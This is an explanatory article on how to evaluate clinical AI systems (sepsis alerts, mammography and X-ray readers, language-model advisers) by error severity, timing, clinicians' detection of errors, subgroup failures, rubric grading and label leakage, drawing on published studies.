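# Evaluating clinical AI systems by error timing and clinicians' ability to detect errors

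## How an AI error turns into harm to a patient

Clinical AI systems are programs trained on past medical records, images or text that give clinicians a warning, a reading of a scan or advice about a patient. The simplest measure of such a system is its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, but accuracy does not measure what happens after the output. A wrong output harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and nobody corrects the mistake while that would still help. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore harm very different numbers of patients. A proper evaluation also has to assess how serious a system's errors are, when in the course of care they occur, and how often clinicians notice them.

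Doctors make many diagnostic errors without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm. A system that prompted doctors to suspect those conditions at the right moment could prevent a good deal of it, which explains much of the interest in the technology. But the technology also worries people who study patient safety. ECRI, a US non-profit that researches health care, ranked "Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma" first on its latest annual list of patient safety concerns, according to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026).

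### Alerts, image readers and language-model advisers

A deterioration alert runs inside the hospital's electronic record. It uses data such as vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that a patient is becoming seriously ill, and it notifies staff when the risk passes a set threshold. With the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, a nurse may open a chart and find a warning that the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted this model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

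Image readers work on X-rays, scans and similar pictures. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to look at.

A doctor can consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text, by typing in a puzzling patient's history and test results and asking which diagnoses to consider or which drug to start. The model gives a finished conclusion in fluent prose, which Sánchez suggests makes it laborious to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, though it would fit the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in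 the review. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Most of the usual metrics come from one small table. Suppose a system examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition it looks for.

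| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| System does not flag the patient | 20 | 820 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly (80 + 820), so its accuracy is 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 820 out of 900, or 91%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 80 out of 160, or 50%. A system that never flagged anyone would also be 90% accurate here, but it would miss all 100 patients with the condition.

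The table describes the system at one threshold. Most systems produce a score, and the hospital or the manufacturer chooses the threshold at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the system scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

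An external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations, which Sánchez reviews, found an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. These figures imply that about 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis and that the model classified roughly 80% of all hospitalizations correctly. That 80% is misleading, because the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and a rule of never sounding the alarm would have been correct for about 93% of hospitalizations.

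Scoring an AI output requires a reference standard, which is the judgement or test result taken as correct, and the choice of standard can change the result a great deal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI breast screening trial. It counts interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed as interval cancers, which gives a sensitivity of about 80%. If the trial had stopped counting on the day of screening, the only known cancers would have been the ones that screening found, and the calculated sensitivity would have been 100%.

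A single summary figure can also hide differences in performance between easy and hard cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of a commercial mammography reader, reports an AUROC of 0.928. The model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. An upgrade from the previous version had raised the first share from 87.1% but had not changed the second, so the newer model improved on cancers that screening was already finding. Not every interval cancer is an error, however. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers and classed 17% as false negatives and 41% as true negatives, meaning that no cancer was visible even in hindsight. The rest showed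 minimal signs.

### The chain from error to harm

An AI error harms a patient through a series of events, and the chain can break at each of them. After the AI makes an error, the clinician has to notice it. The clinician may be looking at another screen when a wrong output appears, and if the AI misses a case, the clinician gets no signal at all. An error that is noticed must still be corrected within the correction window, the time after an AI error in which correcting it still prevents the harm. Some errors that aren't corrected don't harm the patient.

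The chain can be written as a product:

> patients seriously harmed = errors × share not corrected in time × share of those that cause serious harm

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, are each 90% accurate on 1,000 patients, so each makes 100 errors. Clinicians correct 90 of A's errors in time and 30 of B's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Not corrected in time | 10 | 70 |
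| Share of those that cause serious harm | 10% | 20% |
| Patients seriously harmed | 1 | 14 |

An evaluation that reported only accuracy would rank A and B as equals. Correction accounts for a factor of seven in the fourteenfold difference, and severity for a factor of two. The product also shows which changes would reduce harm most. If the manufacturer of B halved its errors, raising accuracy to 95%, B would still seriously harm 7 patients if nothing else changed. If clinicians instead corrected 90 of B's 100 errors, as they do with A's, the number would fall to 2.

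The last factor covers only the errors that clinicians fail to correct, which may be more harmful than errors in general. Suppose that, of the 80 false alarms and 20 missed cases in the table of counts, clinicians correct 76 of the false alarms but only 4 of the missed cases. Suppose also that an uncorrected false alarm never causes serious harm, while an uncorrected miss does so half the time. Sixteen misses then go uncorrected, and 8 patients come to serious harm. An evaluator who multiplied the severity of an average error (10%) by the overall share not corrected (20%) would predict only 2. It is safer to calculate the product separately for each type of error and add the results.

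The product is an incomplete measure of a system because it leaves out the patients whom correct outputs help and the time clinicians spend checking.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease advice, cites a study that followed real errors through most of this chain. The study looked at electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of all cases the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clotting. Drugs that prevent clotting can cause bleeding, but the figures don't cover what happened to patients after the prescription, so they can't be used to estimate the severity factor.

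### How long an error stays correctable

In an ischaemic stroke, where a clot blocks an artery in the brain, the time limits for treatment are counted from the first symptoms. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of its stroke guideline, gives a limit of 4.5 hours for clot-dissolving drugs and supports their use at up to 9 hours for selected patients on the basis of advanced imaging. It strongly recommends removing a clot from the basilar artery, at the base of the brain, for patients with sufficiently severe symptoms who arrive within 24 hours. If an AI image reader misses the blocked artery, the patient loses treatment time while everyone believes the scan is clear. In a trial at four stroke centres that Sánchez describes, automatic detection of blocked arteries, together with group messaging, brought forward the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes.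 The trial was too small to tell whether this improved patients' recovery.

Sepsis has a similar time scale. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for patients with possible septic shock or probable sepsis. Where sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow three hours from first suspicion for a rapid investigation. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind these limits as very low, so an evaluator should not assume that harm begins as soon as a limit has passed. The limits also run from when a clinician recognises or suspects the illness. If the alert misses a patient and nobody suspects sepsis, treatment never counts as late, even though the infection is advancing.

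When clinicians get advice from a language model, the time they have to correct an error depends on the question. *Black Box Warning* anticipates one such error, advice to start antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection. This error is easiest to correct before the patient takes the first dose. Clinicians may have weeks to correct a wrong suggestion about the cause of a mild, slowly developing complaint.

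In cancer screening, the window for catching an error runs to months or years. Sweden invites most eligible women for screening every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and a missed tumour may surface only at the next round, or earlier as a lump. Nobody can tell from the time elapsed whether a given tumour is still curable, but the harm that delay can cause is better known. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, have more aggressive features and higher mortality than cancers found at screening, and more often need invasive treatment.

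A long window for catching an error is of little use if nobody looks at the case again. After a clear mammogram the woman goes home, and no colleague on the next shift reconsiders her case. In the MASAI trial, one radiologist read mammograms with an AI risk score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so giving a low score to a mammogram that contained a cancer also removed the second reader who might have caught the error. Even so, Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support against 1.76 with the standard two readers, which met the trial's test for being no worse.

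### Automation bias and complacency

Whether an AI error harms a patient depends partly on whether someone notices it first. *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief that Biro and Salvador (2025) prepared for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and warns that people do not always review such output well. How far a hospital may rely on clinicians to catch errors is in dispute. Research on why people miss errors by automated systems is older than clinical AI, and much of it comes from aviation.

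Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error), or to fail to act because the automation did not flag a problem (an omission error). Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots flying simulated scenarios in airline-style cockpits, described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, the pilot relies on the automated prompt instead of checking the instruments.

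Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, and half of the students had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Yet students with the aid scored better over the whole task, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Comparing only these totals would correctly show that the aid helped overall, but not that it made students worse at responding to the events on which it failed. The participants were students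 using a joystick, so the effect may not be the same size on a hospital ward.

Complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially one that is usually reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, both tied to where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for that attention, and practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The review found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. This matters for screening, where nearly every case is normal and the dangerous error is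 a cancer that the system labels normal.

Because of these habits of attention, the factors of the product affect one another. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, so clinicians are less able to detect its failures. Suppose system A's manufacturer halves its errors from 100 to 50, but clinicians now trust it more and correct 60% of them in time instead of 90%. Twenty errors then slip through instead of ten, and at the same severity, the more accurate system seriously harms two patients instead of one.

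## Sorting errors by type, severity and patient group

To estimate harm separately for each type of error, an evaluator first needs a record of individual errors, usually an error table. The evaluator draws a sample of the system's outputs, asks clinicians to judge each one against a reference standard, and enters every wrong output as a row. The four rows below are invented.

| Output | Reference standard | Type | Possible harm | Patient group | How plausible the output looks |
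|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sepsis alert | Sepsis | Omission | Severe | Recent surgery | High: the screen shows nothing unusual |
| Sepsis alert | No infection | Commission | Mild | Kidney dialysis | Low: the patient is visibly well |
| X-ray read as clear | Collapsed lung | Omission | Severe | No chest drain | High: the wording is confident |
| Ten times the usual dose | Usual dose | Commission | Severe | Children | Medium: the drug is right |

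An AI system makes a commission error when it reports or recommends something wrong, and an omission error when it fails to report or recommend something needed. Some outputs fit both descriptions. If an image reader describes a collapsed lung as normal, its statement is false, but the patient is affected as they would be by a missed finding, so the table lists it as an omission. Either classification works if the judges agree on it before they start.

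The sample has to include outputs in which the system flagged nothing, or the evaluator will never find a missed case. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system missed 20 of the 840 patients it did not flag. A clinician who reviewed 100 of those 840 records at random would find two or three misses. If the clinician instead checked the system's output for the 100 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, they would find all 20.

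Plausibility is the hardest column to fill in, because a judge who knows the right answer can no longer see the output as a busy colleague would. One remedy is to ask another clinician, who has not seen the reference standard, whether the output looks right. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) put yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five openly available models that read images and answer in text. For all 432 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, two of the models answered that there was none. Their answers were in fluent anatomical language, without hedging, and one model often added that the lungs were "well-expanded". The wording would give a clinician no clue that the answer was wrong. Both models also missed all 432 collapsed lungs in another dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each one on the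 image. These were small models, and the leading commercial systems may not fail in the same way.

### Choosing judges and settling disagreements

The judges' decisions become the reference standard, so their mistakes end up in the results. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) took care to limit this in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years, and the typical patient in the study had 55 documents on file. The researchers tested a language model that searched these documents and the patient's laboratory results to answer clinical questions.

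The researchers asked five questions about each of 100 patients. Two oncologists from a team of four answered each question from the records, without seeing each other's answers or the system's. Seeing the system's answers might have led them to accept its errors, which would then have entered the reference standard. The two oncologists agreed directly on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist settled another 28.6%, and the researchers dropped the remaining 6.2%, which left 469 of the 500 questions.

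The system's answers differed from this reference standard on 115 questions. The haematologist sorted these into six categories.

| Judgement | Looking up one record | Reasoning across dates | Applying criteria across documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 14 | 12 | 7 | 33 |
| Clinically insignificant error | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
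| Both answers defensible | 9 | 12 | 18 | 39 |
| Reference standard wrong | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Technical failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All differing answers | 33 | 46 | 36 | 115 |
| Questions asked | 200 | 179 | 90 | 469 |

Only 57 of the 115 differences were clear errors by the system. In 39 cases the records supported both answers, and in 11 the experts had been wrong. Clinically significant errors were about as common on the simplest questions (7%) as on the hardest (8%), even though agreement with the experts fell from 86% to 65%. Most of the extra differences on hard questions were cases where either answer was reasonable, or errors of little consequence.

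The system's 57 errors amount to 12.2% of the 469 questions. The oncologists had disagreed with each other in substance on 64 questions (13.6%), so by this count the system erred about as often as the experts disagreed. But the haematologist judged 33 of the system's errors (57.8%) clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' disagreements (18.8%).

This comparison could be biased for or against the system. The researchers counted disagreements between experts before the haematologist had settled them, but compared the system with the settled answers, which they think may favour the system. If two oncologists made the same mistake, it would not have counted as a disagreement. The haematologist also knew which answers were the system's when grading them and may have been harsher on it than on colleagues. Another oncologist regraded 46 of the 115 differences without seeing the first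 grades. The two graders' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 over the six categories and 0.80 when the researchers merged them into three levels of severity. The grades therefore look reproducible, but the check covered only the system's answers, so it can't rule out that the haematologist judged the system more harshly than colleagues. Evaluators comparing a system with clinicians should mix their answers and have the judge grade them without knowing which are the system's.

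The system in this study cited the documents behind each answer, and two reviewers checked a sample of these citations. At every level of difficulty, the retrieved documents fully supported at least half of the answers that differed from the experts'. Some of these answers were defensible, so not all of them were errors. Still, a clinician who only opened the cited document would often find nothing wrong.

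### Putting severity on a scale

Moll and colleagues classified errors only as clinically significant or insignificant. A finer scale can distinguish a week's delay from a death, but clinicians often disagree about harm, and more categories give the judges more to disagree about.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used a nine-point scale to grade medical advice from language models in *First, do NOHARM*. The group, led from Stanford University, started with 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent electronically to specialists in ten fields, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. They then listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a certain test or starting a certain drug. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated each action.

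A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the action's value is uncertain, and neither doing it nor omitting it counts as harmful. The scale therefore covers errors of both omission and commission. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one level. This rule prevents a single physician from inflating the count of severe errors, but it may also hide a danger that only one of them recognised.

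In the first version of the paper, which covered 31 language models, the worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of all severe errors. A 2026 revision added ten variants of each case and tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search reference sources before answering. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. For comparison, advice to do nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of harm to real patients. The figures also can't be compared with the myeloma study's 7% figure for clinically significant errors, because the two groups defined serious errors differently.

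NOHARM ranks systems by giving mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking. Nobody had established that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones, and different weights can reverse a comparison. Suppose system C makes 40 mild errors, and system D makes 10 mild errors and one severe one. With NOHARM's weights, C scores 40 and D scores 34, so D looks safer. If a severe error counts as much as 100 mild ones, D scores 110 and C looks safer. Reporting the number of errors at each severity level lets a hospital apply its own weights.

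A mean severity score can also hide serious failures on a particular kind of question. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions by language models, scores the harm in each scenario from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios but 4 in one about reducing harm, where five other models scored 1 or 2. The worst scores therefore belong in the report next to the mean.

### Why omissions are hard to see

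A false statement is visible, so a clinician who doubts it can look it up. But a clinician can notice an omission only if they already know what the answer should have contained, and people often ask a language model for advice because they don't know. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

Judges, too, may overlook what is missing from an answer if they read it first, so somebody has to list the necessary actions beforehand. The quality of that list limits what the evaluation can find. In NOHARM, eight language models proposed the actions, and physicians merged and checked them before the specialists rated them. If none of the eight models thought of an essential step, it could be missing from the list, and no system would then lose marks for leaving it out.

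The list also affects how large the share of omissions appears. In the first version of NOHARM, the researchers included a dummy system that picked actions at random, and omissions made up about 64% of its severe errors. The language models' share was higher, at 76.6%, but much of it evidently comes from how the test is built. The grading was also strict, and the automated grader often marked an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians would arrange without a reminder. An evaluator can allow for this by noting, for each omission, whether a competent clinician would probably have supplied the missing step anyway, because the dangerous omissions are those the clinician would not have filled in.

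### How a good average hides a failing subgroup

Reddy's *When Accuracy is Not Enough* distinguishes random false alarms, which staff can manage, from failures that recur in a specific clinical context and repeatedly harm the same kind of patient. A summary figure does not distinguish the two. A system that detects 95% of cases in nine-tenths of patients and 50% in the remaining tenth still has an overall sensitivity of 90.5%.

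*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model trained to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subgroups within a labelled category. A collapsed lung can kill, and doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, the treated patients raised the overall figure. The model had apparently learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease, and it performed worst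 on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

This discovery depended on a radiologist spotting a pattern. The alternative is to define and label subgroups in advance, which works only for subgroups that somebody has thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with a hip fracture model whose sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of all the fractures but, on these figures, nearly a third of the misses.

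Subgroup failures also occur in products that hospitals have bought. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) used 30,678 scans from one US health system to test a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The tool's sensitivity was 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in the tests the manufacturer submitted to the FDA. Sensitivity was similar for women (87.1%) and men (86.4%) and differed modestly by race, but it varied much more depending on the clot.

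| Patients with a clot | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Clot across the main fork of the artery | 99.3% |
| Main or lobar branches | 91.2% |
| Segmental branches | 82.3% |
| Subsegmental (smallest) branches | 72.9% |
| Acute clot | 89.7% |
| Non-acute clot | 65.3% |

An evaluator should read these figures together with the severity column. The tool found 95.2% of clots that were straining the heart and 82.2% of those that were not. Unlike in the chest-drain case, it did best where the danger was greatest. However, Mansuri and colleagues note that radiologists also have more trouble with small clots, and a tool that mainly finds what radiologists would have found anyway adds little. The true sensitivity may also be lower than they report, because they took the reference standard from radiologists' reports, so a clot that the radiologist overlooked did not count as a miss. They also excluded about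 a quarter of the original scans because the report was uncertain or the image was poor, and those may well be the scans on which a tool errs most.

Researchers have also used algorithms to find patient subgroups that nobody had thought to label. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that detects enlarged hearts, trained and tested on 223,228 chest X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded traits such as age, sex and type of image, and from 10% to 98% across the algorithm's 15 groups. Part of the wider spread is an artefact, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The group with 98% sensitivity consisted largely of patients whom the model had flagged, sick or not, and its specificity was 2%. Recorded traits did not clearly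 explain several of the other groups. The method is useful for choosing which images a radiologist should review, but finding a group this way doesn't establish that the model performs differently for a particular kind of patient.

A real gap between patient groups can be caused by something other than the trait that defines them. For example, earlier work had found that models detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the gap was no longer significant once the researchers had balanced the proportion of men and women with chest drains. Adding more images of the disadvantaged sex to the training data might not have fixed that problem.

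Averages over several diagnoses need to be broken down, just as averages over patients do. The most accurate model that Kale and Bajwa tested answered 70% of questions correctly. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to expand, but it also wrongly reported the condition in 68% of the patients who didn't have it, and it found only 38% of collapsed lungs. Two other models found no collapsed lungs and were barely better than chance overall. Their low overall accuracy revealed the problem because the researchers had made half of the images positive for each finding. With a rarer finding, a model that always reported it absent would have looked accurate, just as never issuing an alert did for sepsis.

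### How many cases an evaluation needs

Serious errors may be rare, and a small sample can easily contain none. If an error occurs in a proportion *p* of outputs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*:

- for an error in 1 of every 100 outputs, about 300 outputs;
- for an error in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, about 3,000 outputs.

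By the same rule, if clinicians find no serious errors in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. An error that affects one answer in 500 would have roughly a 39% chance of not appearing in a sample the size of the myeloma study's.

These numbers apply to every subgroup separately. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, an evaluator needs a random sample of 3,000 to get 300 of them. Sampling the group more heavily requires fewer patients overall. Kale and Bajwa did this by drawing the same number of X-rays for every combination of age band, sex and finding. The overall error rate then doesn't describe the hospital's own patients unless the evaluator weights the groups back to their real proportions.

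A tool's performance can also look better than it is in a small subgroup. The clot-detection tool had a sensitivity of 94.4% among outpatients under 40, compared with 86.8% overall. But only 18 of these patients had a clot, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 100%, which includes the overall figure.

Outputs that resemble one another count for less than independent ones. The revised NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Statisticians express this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if versions of a case are no more alike than different cases and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* versions per case, the effective number of items is

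> *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Wu and colleagues report values of ρ between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. The variants are good for testing whether a system's advice changes when irrelevant details change, but they add little to the chance of finding a rare error.

### What scoring rubrics miss

Few hospitals can spare clinicians to judge thousands of free-text answers, so developers often have a language model, called the grader, score them against a rubric. A rubric lists criteria for answering a question, such as telling the patient to seek emergency care. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

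In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall when an answer contains a medical error. One language model answered questions from three medical benchmarks, and another inserted a single error into each answer without changing the rest. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds, invented studies, unsupported extra diagnoses, missed contraindications and missing steps. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, looked at 117 pairs of answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

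The grader then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half. As with the ordinary AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench scored highest, at 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, scored close to 0.5. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Dose and threshold errors were among those the rubrics detected least often, although the reviewers had agreed that such errors could change a patient's care.

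This happens because a rubric deducts points only for what its writers anticipated. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend paracetamol, an answer with a hundred times the right dose still meets it. Another of the team's experiments supports this explanation. Rubrics in which most criteria named a specific medical fact scored 0.792 on the hardest errors. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, the score fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

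As the first of two remedies, Farrow and colleagues added criteria that named the types of error that had been inserted. With these, the grader caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of needless advice to seek urgent care and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But in ordinary use, the grader would not be given the types of error to look for. It also frequently labelled real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

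The researchers also tried checking the answers against outside evidence. A program split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence on each and marked the unsupported ones. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, it isolated the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric scores had missed. But it also marked claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those marks may be correct, but a hospital that used the program as a filter would have to send more than half of its ordinary answers to a clinician.

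The researchers left omissions out of this test, and this kind of check could not have found them, because missing advice contains no claim to look up. Reviewers can find a missing step with a rubric if the rubric lists it. Some errors will be missed by both methods, and the only way to estimate how many is to have clinicians read a random sample of the answers that passed.

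## Checking whether alerts arrive before clinicians already suspect the illness

A correct alert can be useless if it arrives after clinicians suspect the illness. A sepsis warning adds nothing if the doctor has already ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, but a standard evaluation still counts it as a success because it agrees with the reference standard. To measure how often alerts give clinicians new information, evaluators have to compare when each alert arrived with when clinicians first suspected the illness.

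### Fixing the times of onset and recognition

The method uses stored predictions and has five steps.

1. Choose a definition of the illness and find when each patient first met it. This is the time of onset.
2. Choose a proxy for clinical recognition. Records rarely show when a doctor began to suspect sepsis, so evaluators take the first order that suggests it: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for microbes in the blood) or a lactate test (lactate often rises when the circulation is failing).
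3. Discard every prediction made after onset or recognition, whichever came first.
4. Give each patient the highest of the remaining scores, then recompute the AUROC, and the sensitivity and PPV at the hospital's own threshold.
5. For the patients with sepsis whom the system flagged in time, report the distribution of lead times from alert to recognition.

The first step can change the results a good deal, because no single test defines sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of predictions from the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model against three definitions. The model ran in nine hospitals without showing its output to clinicians.

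| Definition | Encounters with sepsis (of 198,494) | AUROC | Median lead time to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, for US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require clinicians to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected doesn't count as a case under either definition, although that patient had the most to gain from an alert. In *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, a specialist team instead reviewed possible cases within hours of detection, and the study used the time the team confirmed sepsis as its reference point. This method depends less on clinicians' orders, but the team may confirm sepsis after the treating doctors first suspect it, so the measured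 lead times may look too long.

### Label leakage

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders cultures and antibiotics. The model takes in the orders at 10:15, its score passes the threshold, and an alert appears. At 11:30 the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. The alert came 75 minutes before onset but 15 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis.

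This is label leakage, in which the data a model uses to make a prediction includes information that already reflects the answer. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was vulnerable to it. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, its developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would act, and its inputs included antibiotics, which are themselves evidence that a clinician has acted.

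Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They calculated the first version's performance with three cut-offs, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, counting each hospitalization as one patient.

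| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Sepsis patients flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | about 2,980 | 5 |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | about 1,430 | 12 |
| Before sepsis criteria and before any related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | about 750 | 19 |

Of the 2,980 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged at some point, about 1,550 had already met the criteria for sepsis when their score first passed the threshold. Another 680 or so had not, but a clinician had already placed an order. The alert could therefore have given clinicians new information about the remaining 750. For about 3,000 patients, including those the model never flagged, clinicians would have had no warning before they acted or the patient met the criteria. The model flagged roughly 15,000 patients in error whichever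 cut-off applied, so the stricter cut-offs removed true alarms and left nearly all the false ones.

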